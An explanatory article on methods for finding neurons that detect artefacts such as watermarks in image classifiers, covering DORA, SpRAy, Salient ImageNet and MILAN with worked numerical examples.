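# Finding neurons that detect artefacts in image classifiers

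## Background: spurious features, neurons and the images that excite them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs. Nobody decides in advance what the thousands of small units inside them, called neurons, will respond to, and some end up responding to things unrelated to the objects on the list. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) found such a neuron in ResNet18, a small and widely used network. Neuron 154, one of 512 in a layer near the network's output, responds strongly to Chinese characters. The standard version of ResNet18 learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, none of which is for watermarks or Chinese writing.

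The characters come from watermarks, which many of the training photographs carry. Chinese watermarks are especially common in the class "carton". A network that has learned this association can label a carton correctly because of its watermark, and can mistake other watermarked objects for cartons. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the problem because the test photographs usually come from the same collection and carry the same marks. Researchers therefore look inside the network for neurons that detect such artefacts.

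### Spurious features and artefacts

A spurious feature is one that occurs with a class in the training data but isn't part of what makes an image belong to that class. Snow behind a wolf is a common example, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists along with a copyright tag in the corner of horse pictures. An artefact is a spurious feature that is foreign to the task, such as the copyright tag, a pen mark beside a skin lesion, or patient information printed on an X-ray. Snow is spurious for "wolf" but hardly an artefact, since wolves can be found standing in snow.

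Researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a classifier reaches the right answer through a spurious feature. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how an examination showed that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

A formal definition does not settle which features count as spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as the association ⟨y, a⟩, in a training set, between an image's label y and an attribute a that is "non-predictive" of that label. But within the training set the attribute does help to predict the label, or the network would gain nothing by using it. "Non-predictive" therefore has to mean something like "no guide to the label in the situations where people want the classifier to work", and someone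 has to decide which situations those are. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. They found that, in practice, researchers also consider how a correlation changes the model's behaviour, whether it helps or hinders the task, and whether it fits wider norms.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random characters onto photographs and looked for the ImageNet classes whose scores best separated stamped from clean images. For Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits, these were classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", for which writing is a fair cue because web sites and book jackets have writing on them. For Chinese characters, the sensitive classes included "carton", "broom" and "safe", but a caption has no bearing on whether an object is a broom.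 A neuron that responds to text may therefore be useful for recognising one class and misleading for another, so calling it an artefact detector is a judgement about the task as well as the neuron.

### From pixels to class scores

Most networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The sums from one filter form a grid called an activation map, and a filter together with its map makes up a channel. The next layer takes these maps as its input. Early layers learn edges and simple textures, and later ones learn more complex features, as the textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes.

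From here on, "neuron" means the whole computation from the pixels up to a given unit, following Bykov and colleagues. They treat this computation as a function f that turns an image x into a single number f(x), the activation. Textbooks usually use the word for just the small calculation that a unit performs on the outputs of the layer before it.

Each channel produces a whole map, which must first be reduced to one number, either by averaging the map or by taking its maximum. In MobileNetV2, another common network, the last maps measure 7 × 7, which makes 49 values. If a small watermark in one corner of a picture gives a single value of 9.8 and zeros elsewhere, and a faint texture all over another picture gives 0.2 everywhere, both maps average 0.2, but their maxima are 9.8 and 0.2. Averaging can therefore hide a small, sharp mark, while the maximum doesn't measure how much of the picture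 a pattern covers. Neither option alters the network, and ResNet18 has an averaging step built in.

The layer just before the output is the feature-extractor layer. In ResNet18 it delivers 512 numbers, and the last layer turns these into 1,000 class scores, one for each ImageNet class. The score for class k, called its logit, is a weighted sum:

zₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ fⱼ(x)

Here fⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, wₖⱼ is the weight that the last layer gives this neuron for class k, and bₖ is a constant. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A logit is also a function from an image to a number, so it counts as a neuron, called an output neuron. Each output neuron is labelled with the class it should detect, but neuron 154 has no label, so someone has to work out what it does.

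The feature-extractor layer gets most of the attention because people reuse it. In transfer learning, a developer with a new task and few images often takes a network trained on ImageNet, keeps its weights fixed, and trains only a new last layer. The new classifier inherits every neuron in the feature-extractor layer, including any that respond to Chinese characters, even if its own training images contain no Chinese characters.

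### Images that excite a neuron

One way to work out what an unlabelled neuron does is to look for the inputs that activate it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named this technique activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and described two forms of it.

A simple way to find the images that excite a neuron is to run a collection of images through the network and keep those with the highest activations. The results are real photographs and easy to look at. But Erhan and colleagues already noted that somebody has to decide how many images to keep, find out what they have in common, and guess which part of each picture caused the high activation. For example, the ImageNet validation image that most raised ResNet18's logit for "Siberian husky" belonged to the class "dogsled". Bykov and colleagues noticed that pictures with several dogs scored extremely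 high and that snowy backgrounds seemed to raise the score as well. Sled dogs appear in teams and on snow, so the top pictures alone are not enough to tell whether the breed, the number of dogs or the snow raised the logit.

The other form builds the image from scratch. It searches for

x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

that is, for the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed overall strength ρ. Without that limit the search could simply turn up the contrast for ever. The procedure begins with random noise. It computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly, and it moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation. Then it rescales the image to the permitted strength and repeats until the activation stops growing by much.

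Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. They started from nine different noise images for each neuron and were surprised that most of them led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested the pattern made for one neuron on the others, and found that it mostly excited only the neuron it was made for.

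Plain gradient ascent works less well on large classifiers. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran it on GoogLeNet, a much bigger network trained on ImageNet, and got images full of fine, meaningless noise that strongly activated the neurons. They did not fully understand why, but they suspected the layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, since these leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Feature visualisation is activation maximisation with constraints that keep the synthetic image readable, and their version used two such constraints.

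One way to reduce the noise was to stop adjusting pixels directly. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall light and dark to fine ones that carry detail. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of these waves instead, scaled so that all frequencies had equal energy. Gradient ascent then produced much less fine noise, but they could not tell whether the change led to different images or only to the same ones faster.

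The other constraint was to disturb the image at random before every step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Noise patterns that work only in one exact position then lose their effect, which leaves shapes that the neuron responds to anywhere in the picture. A full run took 2,560 steps.

Stronger constraints produce more realistic images. One option is to search only among images from a generator, a second network that has learned to produce realistic photographs, but then it is hard to know which parts of the result come from the neuron and which from the generator. Lighter constraints avoid this problem, but they produce dreamlike images that somebody has to interpret, and it is debatable how well these images show a neuron's behaviour on real photographs. The main advantage of lighter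 constraints for finding artefacts is that they need no existing images. DORA uses this kind of feature visualisation, and the synthetic images for neuron 154 contain strokes that look like Chinese characters.

### Scoring a suspected detector

A resemblance in a synthetic image only suggests what a neuron detects. To check it, Bykov and colleagues copied 998 ImageNet photographs and added seven Chinese characters, drawn at random from the twenty most common, at a random place in each copy. The random order ensured that they were testing the neuron's response to writing rather than to a particular word. They then compared the neuron's activations on the marked and unmarked images using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

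AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked image gives a higher activation than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Suppose three marked images give activations of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.2, and three unmarked ones give 2.4, 0.9 and 0.3. There are nine pairs of one marked and one unmarked image. The marked image has the higher activation in every pair except 1.2 and 2.4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

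A score of 1 means that every marked image outranks every unmarked one, and 0.5 is chance level. A score of 0 is as informative as 1, because the mark then reliably lowers the activation. The 998 marked and 998 unmarked images form 996,004 pairs. Neuron 154 scored 0.94, so the marked image ranked higher in about 936,000 of them.

AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, not on how strongly the neuron fires. If the 5.1 in the example were 51, the score would be the same. AUROC can also understate a real effect. Suppose three photographs have activations of 1, 5 and 9, and the characters add exactly 1 to each. Although every activation rises, only six of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67, because the photographs differ from one another by more than the characters add.

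### What a high score leaves open

A high AUROC is good evidence that a neuron responds to an artefact, but it does not show that the neuron responds to nothing else or that the classifier's answer depends on the artefact. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

Suppose one photograph in 1,000 contains Chinese characters, and a neuron passes some threshold on 90 per cent of those and on 10 per cent of all others. It would do well in the test above. But among 100,000 ordinary photographs, it would pass the threshold on 90 with characters and 9,990 without, so something else must also excite it. Real neurons can respond to odd mixtures of things. Olah and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. They found it by using the optimiser to generate several synthetic images that had to differ from one another, because a single image would have shown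 only part of the mixture. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for neurons that detect several concepts. To show that a neuron responds to only one concept, a researcher has to examine its activations over a wide range of images, and even then the claim holds only for the kinds of image in that range.

Whether a class logit depends on a neuron is determined by how the network uses the neuron's activation. Neuron 154 can change the "carton" logit only by its activation times its weight for that class. If that weight is close to zero, the neuron will barely affect the logit, even if it responds to every Chinese character. Testing for dependence requires changing something, such as the image or the neuron's activation, and observing the classifier's output.

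In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag in the corner. One was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, the other was a neural network, and both did very well on the test images. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The neural network was trained on the same tagged horses, but removing the tag made practically no difference to it, so an artefact in the training data does not by itself show that a classifier uses it.

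Removing the characters from an image tests whether the classifier's prediction depends on the artefact through any part of the network, while setting a neuron's activation to zero tests only whether the prediction depends on that neuron. The results can differ because several neurons in ResNet18 respond to Chinese characters. Setting neuron 154 to zero could leave the label unchanged even though removing the characters from the photograph changes it.

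## Finding artefacts with the training images, 2019 to early 2022

Anyone who has a classifier's training images can study its decisions before looking at any neurons. A heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed to a class score. If the score for "horse" comes mostly from a corner with a copyright tag, the classifier has probably learned to rely on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this problem in their horse classifier this way. Because someone had to look through the heatmaps one at a time, they also devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps before anyone looks through them.

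### Sorting heatmaps into groups

SpRAy takes its heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the pixels. LRP works backwards from the output. At every neuron j it splits the share of the score that has arrived there, Rⱼ, among the neurons i of the layer before:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is how much neuron i contributed to neuron j's activation, and the sum over m covers all of j's inputs. If neuron j has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score.

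SpRAy computes a heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. It then links the most similar heatmaps to form a graph. Spectral clustering finds groups in this graph from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the heatmaps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups usually have some stray links between them, so the first four eigenvalues would only be close to zero, with a jump before the fifth. This jump, called the eigengap, indicates how many groups there are. A person then looks at pictures from each group and judges whether the highlighted feature belongs to the class.

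*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives a clear example with handwritten digits, where half the zeros were red and the rest white. The heatmaps formed two clusters, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups for the horse classifier. In one group the score came from a horse and rider, and in another it came from wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two it came from a source tag. One of these groups had upright pictures and the other had wide ones, presumably because the tag sits in a different place in each format.

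More surprisingly, the neural network, which had passed the horse test, had learned to use padding at the borders of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand, which is good evidence that the sorting helps.

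### From 20 classes to 1,000

Reading eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, replaced this step with a separability score, τ. To compute τ for a class, they group its heatmaps in several ways, compare the distance between groups with the spread inside them for each grouping, and average the results. A high τ suggests that the network arrives at the same label in clearly different ways.

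They applied this to VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and examined classes with high scores. "Carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin-letter watermark also appears in many other classes. "Garbage truck" had a watermark at the bottom left, and "mountain bike" had a grey border with a watermark. Many "laptop" pictures were near-copies of one image, showing the same computer at the same angle on a white background with only the pattern on the lid changing. In "stole", a kind of shawl, the heatmaps highlighted the heads of shop mannequins.

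To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged for themselves which contained a suspected artefact. Within the top 20, τ predicted their judgements well. Within the other two sets its predictions were close to chance, and a few of the lowest-ranked classes contained suspected artefacts. A class with a low τ can therefore still contain an artefact, and a high τ can reflect groups of images that are not artefacts. In "swimming trunks", for example, the two most distinct groups were valid pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, looked like a shortcut.

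Anders and colleagues also tested SpRAy on artefacts they had added themselves, with similar results. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit for each network. SpRAy identified most of the colours that the networks had learned to use. It missed the colour for the digit 8, although that network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they were coloured.

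They also measured what some of the ImageNet artefacts did to the classifier, by pasting each one into every validation image of a 100-class subset. The Chinese characters from "carton" lowered accuracy, and further training with the characters added to pictures of all classes recovered part of the loss. The "garbage truck" watermark hardly mattered, although it had stood out in the heatmaps. A bright patch in a heatmap is thus a reason to run such a test and can't replace it. (In 2023 researchers measured the watermark sensitivity of "carton" and other classes across twenty networks.)

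Anders and colleagues tested whether artefacts can be found without heatmaps, by looking for pictures with unusual activations. They added a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels to a quarter of the "airplane" pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An outlier score computed from the network's activations picked out the patched pictures barely better than chance. When they put the patch on pictures from other classes and relabelled those as airplanes, the same score found them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their explanation is that a patched airplane still has everything else that makes it an airplane, so its activations look normal. The network had only 49.1 per cent accuracy on clean pictures, so the size of the difference may not be the same in better networks.

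### Looking without knowing what to look for

The experts who examined the heatmaps in these studies were already looking for artefacts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help a user who had no particular artefact in mind. They planted the artefacts themselves, so they knew what each network had learned. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or told ten dog breeds apart. The artefacts were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background, each paired with a single class.

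They counted a network as spurious only if adding the artefact to pictures that it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into the artefact's class. A "normal" network had to stay below 10 per cent for every artefact and class. They then compared three families of explanation:

- Four heatmap methods, all based on gradients (LRP was not among them).
- TCAV, for which the user collects pictures of a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. The method then estimates whether moving the network's activations towards that concept raises a class score.
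- Influence functions, which estimate which training images most affected the network's error on a given test image.

Heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions could all expose the tag if the user already suspected it. On tagged hand X-rays, the heatmaps of spurious networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1. For the blurred background, the similarity was 0.21 or less. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when somebody tested for them, but not the blur. When the concepts tested were only the parts of the hand a radiologist would examine, the TCAV results for normal and spurious networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions brought up tagged training images only when the test image was tagged.

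Heatmaps also gave false alarms. Networks that ignored the tag still produced heatmaps with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The harmless watermark on the garbage trucks may be the same kind of false alarm.

On the central question of what heatmaps reveal when the artefact is unknown, the numerical evidence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on clean hand X-rays, where high similarity would mean that a user had nothing to notice. Three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. However, an auditor usually has just one network and no normal one to compare it with.

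The user study is better evidence on this point. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about possible artefacts and the others did not. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal network | No warning, spurious network | Warning, normal network | Warning, spurious network |
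|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious network. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and participants with influence functions also gave the normal network a 3. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network.

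The study covers only image classifiers, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that some methods fall outside their three families. The networks relied very heavily on the planted artefacts, which should have made these artefacts easier to find than natural ones, so the poor results are if anything more worrying. However, participants did not get sorted heatmaps of the kind that had exposed the aeroplane padding, so the study is stronger evidence against browsing through explanations than against SpRAy. An appendix also tests a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats similar segments as concepts. In principle this method needs no prior suspicion of an artefact, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure for the same problem and reached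 a milder conclusion, that some explanations may be effective against unknown artefacts.

### Neurons that crowd workers labelled

Researchers can use neurons to find artefacts without first suspecting a particular one, because the network's neurons serve as the list of candidates and people only have to say what each one responds to. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this on a large scale in *Salient ImageNet*, using a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet18 with 2,048 neurons in its feature-extractor layer. The network had undergone adversarial training, in which each image is altered slightly to increase the network's error and the network learns to classify the altered images. Earlier work had suggested that the neurons of such networks are easier for people to interpret.

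Singla and Feizi picked the five neurons that contributed most to each class, because showing people all 2,048 for every class would have been far too much work. They measured neuron j's contribution to class k by multiplying the weight wₖⱼ by the neuron's average activation over the training images that the network assigned to class k. This product is the average amount the neuron adds to the class's logit on those images.

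Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged each pair of class and neuron. They saw the five images of the class that most activated the neuron, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images that an optimiser had changed to activate it more. The changed images could settle doubtful cases. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but the changed image exaggerated the wires. Singla and Feizi labelled a feature spurious if most workers placed it in the background or on a separate object, and core otherwise.

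Of the 1,160 pairs, from 232 classes, 160 (about 14 per cent) were judged spurious, and these were spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Singla and Feizi chose classes on which several networks did especially well or especially badly, so the 14 per cent isn't an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so examining more neurons per class would probably have found more of them.

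Workers had seen only five images per neuron, but Singla and Feizi wanted to apply each label to 65. For each spurious neuron, they showed workers the five images with the highest activations and the five with the lowest from those 65, and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same thing. Most workers said yes for 152 of the 160 neurons (95 per cent). This supports extending the labels to more images of the same class, but it doesn't test whether the "spurious" label was correct or what else activates the neuron in other classes.

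Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps as masks to test other networks. They added random noise to the regions that a neuron responded to, weak enough to leave the content recognisable, and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost. Its accuracy on clean images of the class "drake" was 95.4 per cent. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 per cent, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 per cent. In 34 of the 93 classes, the drop for some spurious feature exceeded the drop for some core feature by at least 20 per cent. This criterion is generous, because a single such pair of features is enough for a class to count. But across all the classes together, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones, so the problem was not confined to a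 few classes.

These drops show that the standard network depends on what is in the marked regions, but not that any particular neuron in it is responsible, because the labelled neurons belong to a different, adversarially trained network. Much of what the workers labelled spurious was ordinary context, such as water around a duck or food on a plate, rather than artefacts in the narrower sense, such as watermarks or tags.

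### Neurons described in words

The workers only had to choose between a few answers. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that writes a short description of each neuron. It collects the 15 images that excite a neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron fires. A captioning model then proposes descriptions d of what these regions, E, have in common, and MILAN chooses the one with the highest value of

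log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions with d. The second favours descriptions that people rarely use for other neurons. For example, if "objects" has a probability of 0.10 both for these regions and in general, it scores −1.84. "Words on a box", with a probability of 0.08 for these regions but only 0.001 in general, scores higher, at −1.14, and is chosen instead. Both models learned from about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons in seven networks.

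MILAN's developers tested it on a planted artefact. They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half the images. A new ResNet18 trained on these images classified 69.9 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. When every test image carried a random class name, usually the wrong one, accuracy fell to 58.8 per cent.

The developers then had MILAN describe 1,024 of the network's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They switched these neurons off one after another, starting with those whose individual removal did the least harm on images without misleading labels. Switching off 13 raised accuracy on the mislabelled images by 4.9 points, recovering a little under half of the loss. When they applied the same procedure to all neurons, accuracy rose by less than one point, so the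 descriptions had helped them find neurons that contributed to the loss.

The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated because the developers used the mislabelled images to decide when to stop. When they didn't, the gain was 3.1 points. They also knew beforehand that the artefact was text, so they searched the descriptions for words about text. Somebody without that knowledge would have had to read all 1,024 descriptions and judge which were suspicious, though this is feasible because the descriptions are short phrases.

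The descriptions can also be wrong. MILAN described a neuron that responded to brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and one that responded to crowds as "athletes". Its developers call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such descriptions, adds that MILAN has limited use on other tasks because it depends on its collection of human descriptions.

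More fundamentally, all these methods can reveal an artefact only if it appears in the input images. For example, a hospital that has adapted ResNet18 to X-rays and has no access to ImageNet would probably miss neuron 154, because its own images contain no Chinese watermarks. Bykov and colleagues designed DORA for this situation, replacing the missing photographs with synthetic images made from the network itself.

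## How DORA searches a layer without data

The hospital in this example could download ImageNet before it audited ResNet18, but the companies that trained many other networks have kept their training images private. OpenAI, for example, has never released the collection it used to train CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. That collection is much larger than ImageNet. To find the images that most strongly activate a CLIP neuron, an auditor has to search some other collection, and Bykov and colleagues point out that the result can be misleading if that collection doesn't contain the neuron's concept.

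One example is neuron 744 in the last convolutional layer of CLIP ResNet50. The synthetic images for this neuron suggest Star Wars. The ImageNet photographs that activate it most do not, partly because copyright keeps such pictures out of the collection, so someone who saw only the photographs would probably describe the neuron wrongly. A separate technique that searches for text instead of images also pointed to Star Wars, so the label doesn't rest only on someone's impression of a few synthetic images.

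This is a good argument against using ImageNet to study CLIP, but it doesn't show that synthetic images are better when the right photographs are available. ResNet18's training images are public. When Bykov and colleagues ran a million of them through the network, the images that activated neuron 154 most strongly included some with Chinese watermarks, so an auditor could have found this artefact from photographs alone. The case for a data-free search is strongest when the training images are secret or when nobody knows which photographs to collect.

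Bykov and colleagues also objected that SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and may miss artefacts whose shape and position vary. If a watermark moves from picture to picture, its heatmaps may have too little in common to form a group. DORA compares neurons instead of heatmaps, so the watermark's position in the training images matters less.

### Two versions of the claim

Bykov and colleagues described DORA as the "first automatic data-agnostic method for finding infected representations" in the first version of their paper, released in June 2022. They use "representation" to mean a neuron, and call it infected if it has learned something undesirable. That version of DORA generated one synthetic image per neuron, ran ten outlier detectors and reported the neurons that most detectors flagged.

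The journal version, which Bykov and colleagues published in 2023, is more modest. It presents a general framework for studying how the neurons in a layer relate to one another, with the search for undesirable neurons as one use. The framework works with any measure of distance between neurons, including measures that need photographs, and DORA is the special case that needs none. The difference matters because people can judge an automatic detector by how often its alarms are right, whereas users of a framework must decide for themselves what an unusual neuron means.

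### Generating images and recording responses

An auditor using DORA first chooses a layer with k neurons. Neurons in the same layer usually share an architecture and learn features of similar complexity, so it makes sense to compare them. An edge detector from an early layer would look unusual among neurons that detect dogs and cars, but not because it had learned an artefact. For ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues chose the feature-extractor layer, where k is 512.

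The auditor then generates n synthetic images for every neuron, using feature visualisation with m optimisation steps per image. Gradient ascent can stop at a pattern that no small change would improve, even if a very different pattern would activate the neuron more. Different random starts can lead to different patterns, so using several makes the result more stable. Bykov and colleagues used n = 5 and m = 500 for ResNet18, which comes to 2,560 images and 1.28 million optimisation steps.

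They had tested these settings on ResNet18's 1,000 logits, whose intended concepts are known. For each setting, they checked how well the distances between logits matched the distances between the class names, for example in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Using more images per neuron generally helped, but much less than increasing m, the number of optimisation steps, probably because longer runs produced clearer images. They nevertheless cut m to 150 for DenseNet121, another ImageNet network, to save time.

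The next step is to run all the images through the network and record how every neuron in the layer responds to them, including the neurons that they were not made for. If sᵢₜ is the t-th image made for neuron i, the response vector of that neuron is

vᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ (f₁(sᵢₜ), f₂(sᵢₜ), …, fₖ(sᵢₜ))

A neuron's response vector lists the average activation of each of the layer's k neurons on the images made for that neuron. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B. The images made for A activate A at 10 and B at 1 on average, so A's response vector is (10, 1). The images made for B activate A at 2 and B at 8, so B's response vector is (2, 8).

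Averaging over the n images reduces the effect of a single odd image. It also blends images that show different things, so the vector of a neuron that responds to several concepts may not represent any of them well.

Bykov and colleagues compared the synthetic images using the classifier's own activations, because a second network would have added another opaque system to the analysis. Two images therefore count as similar if they excite the same neurons, even if people see little resemblance between them. This is mostly an advantage for an audit, since the classifier's output depends on its activations. But it also means that DORA can't separate two concepts that excite the same neurons in the layer under study.

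### The Extreme-Activation distance

DORA compares two response vectors by the angle between them. The cosine of the angle between vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The Extreme-Activation (EA) distance between neurons i and j is then

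d = √(1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) / √2

For A and B, the sum in the cosine is 10 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 28, and the lengths are √101 and √68, so the cosine is about 0.34 and the distance is 0.58. Each neuron responds strongly to its own images and weakly to the other's, as a cat detector and a car detector might. A cat detector and a tiger detector might have the vectors (10, 8) and (7, 9), because each also responds to the other's images. Their cosine is 0.97, and their distance is 0.12.

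The angle ignores how strongly a set of images excites the layer as a whole. The vectors (10, 1) and (100, 10) point in the same direction, so the distance between them is zero. This is useful because synthetic images can excite some neurons far more than others, depending on how well the optimisation went.

The square root makes the result behave like an ordinary distance, for which a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The simpler measure 1 − cos breaks this rule. Take three vectors that point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. By that measure the two halves of the journey are 0.29 each, or 0.59 together before rounding, while the direct route is 1. With the square root and the division by √2, each half is 0.38 and the direct route is 0.71, so the detour is longer, as it should be. (The formula gives half the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors after both have been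 scaled to length 1.)

The EA distance runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the two vectors point in opposite directions. This can happen with logits, which may be negative. Activations in ResNet18's feature-extractor layer are never negative, so two neurons there can't be more than 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.6 is therefore large in that layer, although it looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1.

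### Two neurons or the whole layer

The calculation for A and B used only their responses to each other's images. Bykov and colleagues call this the pairwise form. In a layer of 512 neurons, the pairwise distance between neurons 3 and 154 would be calculated without the other 510. The layer-wise form, DORA's default, uses the complete response vectors.

The two forms can give quite different answers. Suppose that A and B belong to a layer with eight other neurons, and that each of these eight responds with 6 to A's images and also with 6 to B's. The layer-wise cosine is then

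(28 + 8 × 36) / (√389 × √356) ≈ 0.85

and the distance is 0.27, compared with 0.58 in the pairwise form. A and B barely respond to each other's images, but those images affect the rest of the layer in the same way. For example, A might detect Chinese characters and B Latin letters, with the other eight neurons responding to thin dark strokes.

Now suppose that four of the eight respond with 6 to A's images and not at all to B's, while the other four do the reverse. The layer-wise distance rises to 0.66. The layer-wise form is therefore better at showing whether two neurons respond to related things, because it includes everything else that their images excite. However, each distance then depends mostly on neurons other than the two being compared, and these can lower it even if they would respond with 6 to almost any picture.

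### Differences in baseline

The EA distance is sensitive to how active neurons are on an ordinary picture, which may differ between neurons. Adding 10 to every activation in the first example changes the response vectors to (20, 11) and (12, 18) and reduces the distance from 0.58 to 0.24. The neurons discriminate between the two sets of images exactly as before, since A still responds 8 more strongly to its own images than to B's, and B responds 7 more strongly to its own than to A's.

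Differences in scale have a similar effect. If A's activations become ten times as large while B's stay the same, both vectors point mostly along A's axis.

| Invented case | Images made for A | Images made for B | Cosine | EA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different concepts | (10, 1) | (2, 8) | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Similar concepts | (10, 8) | (7, 9) | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Different concepts, 10 added to every activation | (20, 11) | (12, 18) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
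| Different concepts, A's activations multiplied by 10 | (100, 1) | (20, 8) | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The usual remedy is to standardise each neuron's activations by subtracting their average over many ordinary images, then dividing by their standard deviation over the same images. This removes both the added 10 and the factor of 10. But it requires ordinary images, so the data-free form of the EA distance omits this step.

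The journal version also includes a variant for people who have images, and this variant does standardise the activations. It replaces the synthetic images with photographs. For each neuron, it draws n random subsets from a collection of photographs and keeps, from each subset, the photograph that activates the neuron most. It then averages the whole layer's responses over these n photographs, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

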